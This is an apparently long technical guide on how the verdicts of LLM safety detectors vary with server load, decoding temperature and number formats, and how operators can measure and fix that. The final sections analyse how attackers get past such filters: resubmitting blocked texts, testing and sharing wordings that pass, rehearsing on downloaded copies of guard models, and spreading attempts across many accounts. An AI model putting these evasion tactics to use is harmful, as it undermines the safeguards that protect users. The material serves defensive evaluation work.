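With ordinary routing, the same token can go to different experts only because of rounding. The router chooses experts from the token's own scores, but if two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can swap one for the other and change the rest of the calculation. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) therefore describes the router as an amplifier of numerical differences. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports such swaps during training, where rounding differences at first changed almost no decisions except near-ties. By the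 16th training step, the typical changed decision had a margin 380 to 700 times smaller than the typical unchanged one.

It is less clear how much this matters when a finished model is answering requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) sent a prompt repeatedly, varying the other requests in the batch, and counted the distinct answers. One ordinary model gave one answer and another gave two, while one mixture-of-experts model gave two and another gave between three and four. The models also differed in other ways, and the experiment didn't record which experts they used, so it can't show that routing caused the difference.

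*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for making servers batch-invariant, also has mixed results. On the serving program SGLang at its standard settings, changing the load altered more texts for a mixture-of-experts model than for an ordinary one. But in a separate test of 26 changes to the batch or the cache, the ordinary model's scores changed in nine cases and the mixture-of-experts model's in five.

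Some optional techniques do create a separate dependence on other requests:

- *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) limits how many tokens each expert may take and discards the excess, so a token can lose an expert because other tokens filled it up.
- *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) speeds up a server by choosing experts in a way that reduces the number needed by the whole batch.
- A method called BatchTopK shares out a budget of experts across the batch. In tests for *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025), it was most accurate when the batch size matched the one used in training, and got worse as the batch grew.

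Batch-invariant kernels can't fix any of these, because the method itself makes results depend on the batch, even with perfect arithmetic. Xin and colleagues describe another case, in which a server compresses numbers to 8 bits using a scale it calculates from the whole batch, so one large value in somebody else's request changes the rounding of yours. An operator who wants repeatable verdicts has to keep such features switched off.

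### What it takes to flip a verdict

If the detector answers with a single token, the verdict flips only when the numerical shift moves the margin across the cutoff, which is zero for greedy decoding.

In this invented example, an input on a quiet server scores 20.125 for "unsafe" and 20.000 for "safe", a margin of 0.125, and the detector blocks it. When the server is busy, "unsafe" drops by one BF16 step and "safe" rises by one, so the margin becomes −0.125 and the detector allows the same input. The same shift would reduce a margin of 3 to 2.75, and the detector would still block that input.

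If no shift exceeds 0.25 and 1% of inputs have margins within 0.25 of the cutoff, at most 1% of inputs can change verdict. The same reasoning applies to an encoder, which also computes its output from rounded sums. Choosing a different threshold only changes which inputs are at risk. A threshold of 0.1, for example, puts the cutoff at about −2.2, so the inputs at risk are those with margins near −2.2. Sending close calls to a human reviewer prevents a small shift from turning a block straight into an allow, but some inputs will then lie on the boundary between "block" and "review" and can still change verdict.

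Rounding has many more chances to change the verdict when a detector reasons before it answers. Suppose that at each token there is a 0.2% chance that the top two candidates are close enough for a change in load to swap them. A one-token verdict then has a 0.2% chance of changing. Over 400 tokens of reasoning, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.998^400, or about 55%. After the first swap, the model is continuing a different text. If one in ten of these altered texts ends in the opposite verdict, about 5.5% of runs disagree with the original. As with sampled reasoning, the final margin does not indicate this risk.

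Xin and colleagues measured how often a change in a model's output text also changes its final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, using SGLang's standard settings and greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 484 and 16. The share of text changes that also change the answer could well be higher for a detector, because a mathematics problem has one right answer that different arguments can reach, and a borderline safety judgement may not.

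Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads. An operator watching only average accuracy would hardly have noticed that individual answers were changing.

### Setting up a self-hosted detector

Customers of a commercial API can't choose the kernels or the batch size. An operator who runs an open-weight model can control both, and a reasonable procedure looks like this:

1. Have the detector give its label first, so that rounding has only one token choice to affect.
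2. Fix the type and number of GPUs, the number format and the version of the serving software, and record them with each verdict.
3. Turn on the serving program's batch-invariant or deterministic mode.
4. Send the same inputs alone and amid heavy traffic, with an empty cache and a full one, and compare the scores as well as the verdicts. A verdict can stay the same while its margin moves.
5. Repeat the comparison after every upgrade.

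In vLLM, the operator turns on batch-invariant mode by setting the environment variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature was still in beta in late 2026 and runs on NVIDIA GPUs with a compute capability of at least 8.0 and on some AMD and Intel chips. The list of tested models includes many from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families but not Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, so the fourth step matters for an operator using either. vLLM's *Reproducibility* says that this mode is the only way to get reproducible results from a live vLLM server, and that results repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

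SGLang has a similar switch, --enable-deterministic-inference. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports 50 trials that SGLang's developers ran at launch on prompts that shared a beginning. Normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, and deterministic mode always produced one. Deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models at launch, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes a configuration for one such model.

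SGLang also lets users choose the attention backend, the code for the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. In deterministic mode, FlashAttention 3 and Triton can reuse the cached beginning of a prompt, but FlashInfer can't. With FlashInfer, a detector with a long system prompt would have to reprocess that prompt for every input.

The modes don't work equally well for every model. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 by comparing the scores of every token in the vocabulary, bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, both of vLLM's backends passed all the comparisons, as did SGLang with FlashAttention 3. SGLang with Triton gave the same scores whatever the batch, but the scores it computed while generating text matched those it computed when reading the same text as input in only 3 of 384 cases. This mismatch would matter less to a detector that answers with one token,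 because the model computes that token's scores while reading the input.

With Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons in every category and with either backend. Changing the batch left the scores identical in 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons, depending on the combination. vLLM doesn't list this model as tested, and the test is much stricter than a detector needs, since a difference in the last bit of an irrelevant word's score counts as a failure. Still, the results show that turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical scores for a model that nobody has checked.

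### What repeatability costs

Most of the slowdown comes from adding numbers the same way for every batch size, even where another way would be faster. Several research systems try to avoid this slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix the values that decide which kernel runs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and leaves the kernels unchanged. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, then checks them using a fixed order of addition and redoes any that don't match.

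| Method | Cost compared with normal serving | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, first version | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode at launch | 34% more time on average with two of its three backends | LMSYS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per output token | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per output token | Xin and colleagues |
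| Fixed choice of kernels (Detent) | about 1.1 times the time per output token | Xin and colleagues |
| Fixed batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more time | *BlockLock* |
| FP32 instead of BF16 | twice the time and memory | Yuan and colleagues |

The rows come from different models and workloads, and the developers of Detent and BlockLock were comparing their own systems with the alternatives. *BlockLock* reports a slowdown of a little over double for vLLM's mode, well below the top of Xin's range. Xin's largest gaps arose when requests came in faster than the slower modes could handle them and queued up. In a rerun at loads each mode could keep up with, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases reported.

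The models in these tests also wrote fairly long answers. A detector that returns one token spends nearly all its time reading the input, so its slowdown could be quite different. Matrix multiplication makes up much of that work, and He's batch-invariant version was about 20% slower than the standard one.

A detector that runs in one of these modes should have its own server. In a test for *LLM-42*, one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%.

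FP32 makes the shifts much smaller whatever causes them, including a change of GPU, but doesn't eliminate them. Batch-invariant kernels eliminate the effect of server load, but the scores can still change when the request goes to a different type of GPU. An operator with mixed hardware may therefore get more from FP32. The extra memory is manageable for a small guard model. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes in BF16 and 28 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues also developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers differed between configurations.

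Once the operator chooses a number format, it has to stay the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that greedy outputs differ between number formats, so switching to a lower-precision format can change verdicts even on a batch-invariant server.

A table of stored verdicts avoids these drawbacks, but it doesn't help if the operator loses it or if an auditor wants to recompute an old verdict to check that the detector produced it. Recomputing a verdict requires the original weights and prompt, the same hardware and software, and a serving mode that has passed the comparison in step four.

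## Measuring whether a detector repeats its verdicts

Operators who run a model themselves can check whether its scores match bit for bit across runs. Customers of a commercial API often see only the verdict, but they can measure repeatability by sending the same input many times and calculating its flip rate, the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one. An input that gets "block" 97 times and "allow" 3 times has a flip rate of 3%. With two possible verdicts, the rate can't exceed 50%.

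### Running the test

1. Choose the inputs. Take a random sample of ordinary traffic, a set of known attacks, and many inputs near the boundary between block and allow. If the detector returns probabilities, pick inputs close to the threshold. If it doesn't, run several hundred candidates ten times each and keep those that get both verdicts. Use fresh runs for the measurement itself, because inputs chosen for having flipped will look worse than they are in the runs that got them chosen.
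2. Fix every setting, store a hash of the complete prompt with each run, and switch off any table of stored verdicts, which would make any detector look perfect.
3. Spread the runs over several days, at quiet and busy hours.
4. Convert each answer to block or allow with the parsing rule of the live system, and compare only those verdicts.
5. Report the flip rate of each input with the number of runs and an interval, and keep the three groups of inputs apart.

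A provider's caches can interfere with step two. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four commercial models choose the better of two answers, ten times per pair, at temperature zero. Ayyagari did not bypass caching, so the measured flip rates are lower bounds. Adding a random string to each prompt would defeat a cache, but it would also change the tokens, so the string could cause a flip. *Jagged Judges* (2026) separates the two effects by using ten plain repetitions at temperature zero and another ten with a random string. Frontier models gave a different verdict in 2% to 9% of such trials.

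Comparing texts instead of verdicts in step four makes a detector look much less consistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models, ten times each, at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned exactly the same text in 98.5% of comparisons and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.5%. Ayyagari tested the same two models as judges of answers. On one benchmark, two runs gave different verdicts 0.13% of the time with Haiku and 3.57% with Sonnet. The prompts and platforms differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but Sonnet's verdicts were evidently far more consistent than its wording.

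Unreadable answers can also change the flip rate. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, the software could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers because they hit the length limit before giving one. A researcher can leave such answers out, but an operator has to count them as the live system would. If the live system treats an unreadable answer as "allow", an input with nine "block" verdicts and one unreadable answer has a flip rate of 10%.

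### How many runs

If an input has a flip rate of f, the chance that n independent runs all give its most common verdict is (1 − f)^n. For f = 1%, 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, so 299 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip.

| Flip rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a flip | Chance of seeing one in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 89% |
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% |
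| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% |

If n runs produce no flip, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit on the flip rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. So 299 unanimous runs support the claim that the flip rate is below 1%, while ten support only the claim that it is below 26%.

If some runs do flip, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it still works when the rate is close to zero. With p as the observed flip rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

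(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Three flips in 299 runs give p = 1.0% and an interval from 0.3% to 2.9%.

All these figures assume independent runs, but runs sent in the same minute share the same server load, so their results may be correlated. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with Leslie Kish's design effect. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, recommends using it in evaluations. For groups of m runs with a correlation of ρ within each group, the design effect is 1 + ρ(m − 1). Suppose an operator makes the 299 runs in 13 sessions of 23, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session. The design effect is then 3.2, so the 299 runs carry as much information as about 93 independent ones. If no verdict flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is 3.2% instead of 1%. Dividing the same number of runs into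 more, shorter sessions would lower that limit.

Running 1,000 inputs 299 times each would take 299,000 requests, so it is more practical to run each input in a large set ten times. The operator can reserve 299 runs for borderline inputs and those where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. To estimate the average flip rate for the large set, the operator should first calculate each input's flip rate, then base the margin of error on how much those rates vary between inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating all the runs as independent observations, because ten runs on one input provide little information about any other input.

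### Different things called a flip rate

Published flip rates are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Suppose ten runs on an input give nine blocks and one allow. Under the definition used here and in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the flip rate is 10%. Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 9 out of 45, or 20%. Other researchers measure the share of inputs whose verdict changed at least once, so this input would count as one that changed.

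That last measure rises with the number of runs. An input with a true flip rate of 5% has a 23% chance of flipping at least once in five runs and a 64% chance in twenty. A report that a quarter of inputs flipped therefore means little unless it also gives the number of runs.

Averages also hide large differences between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini chose between two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. Its mean flip rate was 13.3%, but its median was 4.0%. It never changed its verdict on eight questions, and its flip rate was above 20% on another eight.

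### Ordinary traffic and hostile inputs

A test on ordinary traffic makes a detector look more repeatable than it will be under attack, because only a small share of items get different verdicts from run to run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found that 4.9% of pairs of runs disagreed across one whole benchmark, but about 40% disagreed on the items whose verdict ever changed. Those items made up roughly one in eight of the total, and the benchmark-wide rate depends on how many of them the test set contains.

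Suppose a detector has a flip rate of 0.01% on clear inputs and 10% on close calls. If 2% of ordinary traffic is close calls, the average flip rate is 0.21%, and the operator might reasonably describe the detector as stable. If 60% of hostile inputs are close calls, the average flip rate for hostile inputs is 6%, nearly thirty times higher, with the same detector and settings.

Hostile inputs tend to fall near the detector's cutoff because an attacker usually starts from a text that the detector blocks and changes it until it passes. If each change lowers the margin a little and the attacker stops at the first success, the last few attempts all lie near the cutoff. Some attacks end up far from it, though. The encoders that Biswas tested scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe. A detector like that will allow the same attack on every run, so a low flip rate on hostile inputs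 is good only if the repeated verdict is "block".

There are fewer measurements for safety tasks than for grading answers. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) resubmitted unaltered inputs to several LLM judges, which changed their answers in 4.0% to 8.6% of cases. Llama Guard 3, run on the researchers' own hardware, never changed its verdict when classifying a set of emails as phishing or legitimate. One of the LLM judges, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't accept temperature zero, so part of the variation may be ordinary sampling. Li and colleagues used these rates as a baseline for their attack tests. Without a baseline, a verdict that would have changed anyway can be mistaken for a successful attack.

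### When all the judgements must agree

Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm studied how much a judge's randomness distorts measurements of jailbreaks. Their judges, the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, decided whether a model's response was harmful. Judging responses differs from blocking inputs, but in both cases the verdict comes from a margin.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published jailbreak methods (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five target models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma 3 1B and Granite 4.0 1B. Researchers normally count a jailbreak as successful if the judge labels the response harmful once. Monteuuis and colleagues instead required k separate judgements of "harmful", a rule they call Consistency for Attack Success, and compared k = 1, 5 and 10.

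At judge temperature 0, the measured success rate was the same for every number of judgements k, in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. At temperature 1.0, it was 15 to 54 percentage points lower. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo at k = 10. Monteuuis and colleagues write in their introduction that a higher judge temperature inflates success measured with a single judgement by up to 54 points. Their results section instead reports a decrease, and the 54-point change was for ten judgements, not one, so the results are the better guide.

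The arithmetic also supports a fall. If the judge labels a response harmful with probability p, the chance that all k judgements agree on "harmful" is p^k. With greedy decoding, p is 0 or 1, so p^k equals p for any k. With sampling, a response at p = 0.9 is labelled harmful 90% of the time in a single judgement but only 35% of the time in ten out of ten. A drop from 86% to 32% could therefore occur without an erratic judge, if each response in that 86% were labelled harmful in about 91% of runs, which corresponds to a margin of roughly 2.3 at T = 1.

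At a judge temperature of 0.5, going from one judgement to ten lowered measured attack success by 12 to 24 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the attacks. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Changing the target model's temperature moved the results by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. When Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the ten-judgement rule while collecting the jailbreaks, success at k = 10 rose by 12 to 30 points, which suggests that borderline responses had caused much of the loss.

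The precision of these numbers is unclear because the paper gives two sample sizes. The results section mentions 10 prompts, while the appendix calculates its intervals from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. The larger number looks wrong, since the prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful set has only 100 items. With 50 cases (10 prompts with five seeds each), the Wilson interval around 86% runs from 74% to 93%. With 5,000 cases, it would run from 85% to 87%. The main effect still holds with the smaller sample, because even the wide interval is far above the one around 32%, which ends at 46%.

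The flat results at temperature 0 also come from judges that Monteuuis and colleagues ran on their own two GPUs, where no other customers' traffic could change the batches. An operator who gets the same flat results on a test machine still has to repeat the test on the live service.

### Refusals that change between runs

A model that answers users also makes a safety decision when it refuses a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often that decision changes. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

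| Model | Five runs at T = 0 | Five runs at T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so it can't explain the changes at T = 0. These came partly from numerical variation on the server. Llama gave identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

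The judge, Claude, also caused some of the changes. Larsen had left it at the API's default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently each time. Among requests whose five greedy responses were identical, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at T = 0 therefore came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen 2.5's other responses, it would account for about 51 of the 81. Nobody has tested that, and requests with identical responses may well be easier or harder to label than the rest. Larsen could not check the judge this way on Gemma or Qwen 3.

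With three labels, a result can also change in more ways than with a detector's two. The average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial answers with full ones, and to 11.4% when Larsen merged them with refusals. The study is also limited by its few seeds, small models, and use of only undisguised harmful requests.

Testing with blunt requests probably makes the models look steadier than they would be against an attacker's wording. Requests with obvious danger words got more consistent decisions than others, although the correlation was weak (0.18). In every model, requests that got full answers more often also got less consistent decisions. Like a sample of ordinary traffic, a test set of blunt requests contains too few borderline cases.

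### A steady judge can still be wrong

Setting Larsen's judge to temperature zero would have removed most of its inconsistency, but its labels might still have been wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human ratings of responses that four open-weight models gave under attack. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

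On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Moving the threshold didn't help much. Schwinn and colleagues calculated the probability that one judge would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one. For attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, this ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, while guessing would give 0.5.

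These numbers apply to a hard selection of cases. To reduce labelling, Schwinn and colleagues showed people only the responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the easy refusals, which the four judges would probably have labelled correctly, so 57% estimates accuracy on flagged responses rather than on everything a judge sees. The flagged responses matter most here because they determine whether an attack counts as a success. In Monteuuis and colleagues' experiment, the greedy judges may have counted the same responses as harmful every time and been wrong about many of them.

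### What temperature zero hides in an average

Greedy decoding also affects how precisely a test can estimate a detector's average pass rate. A harmful input's pass rate is the probability that the detector allows it on one attempt. Miller describes the problem for true-or-false questions, and the same mathematics applies to a detector.

Let x be the pass rate of an input at T = 1, and suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the harmful inputs. The mean of x is 1/2 and the mean of x² is 1/3, so the variance between inputs is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. With greedy decoding, every x below 1/2 becomes 0 and every x above it becomes 1, so half the inputs always fail, half always pass, and the variance between inputs triples to 1/4.

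At T = 1 there is also randomness within each input, because the detector draws its verdict. This adds x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. A single run per input therefore has a total variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, the same as with greedy decoding. But at T = 1 the operator can reduce the 1/6 by repeating the runs, or eliminate it by reading the probabilities. With greedy decoding all of the variance lies between inputs, and only more inputs can reduce its effect. For a test on 1,000 harmful inputs:

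| Method | Variance per input | Standard error of the average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run at T = 1 | 1/4 | 1.6 points |
| Ten runs at T = 1 | 1/10 | 1.0 point |
| Probabilities at T = 1 | 1/12 | 0.9 points |
| Any number of greedy runs | 1/4 | 1.6 points |

The average from the greedy test has a 95% interval of about 3 points on each side, because another sample of 1,000 inputs would have given a different average. An operator who repeats the test ten times on the same inputs and gets the same average each time may wrongly conclude that the figure is exact.

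Rounding can also shift the average. In Miller's other example, x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The true average at T = 1 is 2/3, but a greedy test returns 3/4, and more testing will not correct the error.

Miller recommends against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. An operator who will run the detector with greedy decoding has that purpose, so a greedy test is the right way to predict its verdicts. The results should include the probabilities where the API provides them, because detectors with identical greedy results can differ in how easily their verdicts change. For example, two detectors can block the same 900 of 1,000 attacks, one with P(unsafe) around 0.99 and the other around 0.55. A small edit to the system prompt could undo many of the second detector's blocks. The even spread of probabilities is also an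 assumption. For a detector whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, the two temperatures give almost the same result.

### What repeatable verdicts are good for

Repeatability makes a detector easier to maintain and audit. Regression testing is probably the clearest example. An operator keeps a file of inputs with their expected verdicts and reruns it after every change of prompt, model or software. With 2,000 inputs that each have a flip rate of 1%, two runs of an unchanged detector differ on about 40 of them (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,000). An edit that breaks ten verdicts would be hard to spot among those. With a repeatable detector, those ten would be the only differences, and the operator could trace each one to the edit. If the operator also records margins, the tests can reveal inputs that have moved closer to flipping, such as one whose margin drops from 3 to 0.2 while its verdict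 stays the same.

Repeatable verdicts also help with appeals. When someone asks why the detector blocked a harmless message, a reviewer can resubmit it, removing one sentence at a time, to find the passage that causes the block. If the verdict doesn't repeat, the message may go through on the second try, and the reviewer can't tell whether anything in it was at fault. Repeatability also means that two people who send the same text under the same settings get the same treatment. But rerunning the detector doesn't provide an independent check, so a person still has to decide whether the block was justified.

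After a harmful input gets through, investigators need to know whether the detector allowed it or the surrounding software never sent it to the detector. They can replay the incident with the stored prompt, snapshot and settings. If a repeatable detector allows the input again, they have a test case for any repair. If it blocks the input, something in the record is missing or wrong. With a detector that samples, one replay is weak evidence, because an input that passes 5% of the time needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of passing at least once. When the provider doesn't allow greedy decoding, investigators depend on what the operator saved at the time, so the log should hold the complete prompt, the raw answer, the parsed verdict and any probabilities returned with it.

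## What a fixed verdict changes for an attacker who tries again

If a detector repeats its verdicts, investigators can replay an incident, and an attacker can reuse a text that got through. But the attacker can't get a blocked text through just by resending it. Which effect matters more depends on whether the attacker sends the same text again or tries a new wording.

One formula covers both cases. If each attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

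1 − (1 − p)^n

### Sending the same text again

If a detector that samples at T = 1 blocks a harmful input with probability 0.6, the chance that the input passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 0.92. At temperature zero the same input never passes, because its margin is positive (about 0.4).

The reverse happens with an input that the sampling detector blocks with probability 0.4. The input's margin is about −0.4, so a greedy detector allows it every time and the attacker needs only one attempt.

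| Chance of a block at T = 1 | Passes at least once in 5 runs | Passes all 5 runs | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.00 | never passes |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.01 | never passes |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.08 | always passes |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.59 | always passes |

An attacker who wants a single harmful answer from a chatbot needs to get past the classifier only once, while one who plants an injection in a thousand emails wants it to get through nearly every time. Monteuuis and colleagues consider a jailbreak that works reliably more dangerous than one that succeeds once by chance. Greedy decoding removes this distinction, because a jailbreak that succeeds once will succeed every time on the same input.

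If a detector samples its verdicts, an attacker can resubmit the same input until it passes. An input that is blocked 99% of the time has a 95% chance of passing at least once in 299 attempts. Greedy decoding prevents this only if the model also produces the same scores on every run. If server load flips the verdict on a blocked input in 0.5% of runs, 200 attempts spread over different hours have a 63% chance of including a pass. Storing the first verdict and reusing it whenever the same input returns removes that chance as well.

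### Trying new wordings

Suppose that 5% of new wordings pass a fixed detector, and that whether one wording passes is independent of whether the others do. An attacker who tries sixty wordings has a 95% chance of at least one success. The chance is the same for sixty attempts on a random detector that lets every text through 5% of the time, whether the attacker uses sixty wordings or repeats one.

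The two detectors differ after the attacker's first success. The wording that passed will pass the fixed detector on all of its next 1,000 uses, but it will pass the random one on about 50.

A fixed verdict helps an attacker who can test wordings first. Without testing, an attacker who picks one wording and sends it 1,000 times gets through 50 times on average with either detector. With the fixed detector, that average consists of a 5% chance of 1,000 passes and a 95% chance of none. By testing 60 wordings first and discarding those that fail, the attacker raises the expected number of passes from 50 to about 950. With the random detector, testing doesn't help in this example because every wording has the same chance of passing.

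An attacker can also easily share a successful wording with others, who can use it without any testing. The operator can block that exact text once somebody reports it, but small variations will often pass too. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers and credited their simulated attacker with only one altered version of each image, reasoning that changing a few pixels of a successful image would very probably produce another. The same is likely true of text that scores well below the cutoff, since an extra comma would rarely raise its score past it.

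In practice, a classifier's verdicts on different wordings are rarely independent. Sixty light edits of one blocked text may all fail for the same reason, so a careless attacker could need far more than sixty attempts, while one who learns from each verdict may need fewer.

### What an attacker learns from each answer

A fixed detector gives the same wording the same verdict every time, so an attacker needs only one query to find out whether a wording passes. If the detector also shows its score, the attacker can learn from blocked attempts too. For example, an edit that reduces the margin from 3 to 2 lowers P(unsafe) from 0.95 to 0.88, which shows the attacker that the edit helped even though both versions are blocked.

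*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) describes how an adversary can build a working imitation of a classifier from its accept and reject decisions alone. Its example is a system that distinguishes people from bots by mouse speed and click time. An LLM detector uses far more than two measurements, so it is presumably much harder to imitate.

Random verdicts make each answer less informative. Suppose one wording passes 40% of the time and another 45%, and the attacker wants to know which is better. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of queries for each wording:

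n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 1,500 queries for each wording. Larger differences take far fewer queries, with about a dozen per wording enough to tell a 5% pass rate from a 50% one. The noise disappears if the detector shows its probabilities, because the attacker can read off each pass rate with one query.

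An attacker also does not need to be this certain before acting. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combine the answers. One simulated attacker used Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours the options that have worked best so far while still trying others. It saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request, and it succeeded 99.4% of the time. An attacker who always presented requests the same way succeeded 47.2% of the time.

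Retries are especially useful to an attacker who needs several pieces to pass. Sun and colleagues calculate the attacker's chance of success by multiplying 1 − (1 − r)^R over all the pieces, where r is the best pass rate available for a piece and R is the number of tries allowed per piece. Their tasks averaged about four pieces. With four pieces that each pass half the time, an attacker succeeds 6% of the time with one try per piece and 77% of the time with four.

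The service learns less than the attacker from a blocked request. The attacker learns that this version doesn't pass, but the service still doesn't know whether it stopped an attack or turned away an ordinary user.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Some attackers never see a verdict. Someone who hides an injection on a web page may not know which assistants will read it or what their detectors decide. But if an operator uses an open-weight guard model, the attacker can download the same model and test wordings on it. *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents a way to detect attacks on image classifiers, describes the general approach of preparing an attack on a similar model, then using it on the real target.

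An attacker who has a copy of the detector can rehearse without querying the operator's system. In the formal model that Sharad and colleagues use, an attacker with complete knowledge of a classifier gains nothing from querying it, since they can calculate the answers themselves. For an LLM detector, complete knowledge includes the system prompt, the template and the threshold as well as the weights. If the attacker's copy matches the live system in all of these and the detector uses greedy decoding, a wording that passes on the copy will also pass on the live system, except perhaps in a near tie.

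A copy of the detector can help an attacker even if it doesn't match the live one exactly. Suppose the attacker doesn't know the system prompt, and only 80% of the wordings that pass on the copy also pass on the live detector. The first live attempt then succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 5% without a copy. Testing on a copy helps less against a detector that samples. The attacker can find each wording's exact pass rate and choose the best one, but the live verdict still depends on a random draw.

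Keeping the weights private makes it harder for an attacker to test attacks in advance, although the attacker may be able to build an imitation of the classifier. *When Not to Classify* (2017) cites research in which perhaps ten thousand queries or more were enough to closely copy a commercial classifier, and the attacker then no longer needed the service. Those classifiers were much simpler than an LLM, so the number may not carry over. Repeatable verdicts probably make copying easier, because each query returns a training example with no random variation in its label.

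### Limits on attempts

An operator can lock an account after a few blocked requests. If 5% of wordings pass, an attacker who gets three tries has a 14% chance of success. An attacker with twenty accounts gets sixty tries, which raises the chance to 95%.

Attackers with money can get large numbers of accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a report by Anthropic, describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced banned ones. The customers wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, not to get past a detector, but at three tries each, 20,000 accounts would provide 60,000 attempts.

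Attempt limits are more effective when the pass rate is low. At a pass rate of 0.1%, twenty accounts with three tries each give an attacker only a 6% chance of getting through at least once, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,000 accounts. Attempt limits can therefore make a good detector much harder to beat, but they can't make up for a poor one.

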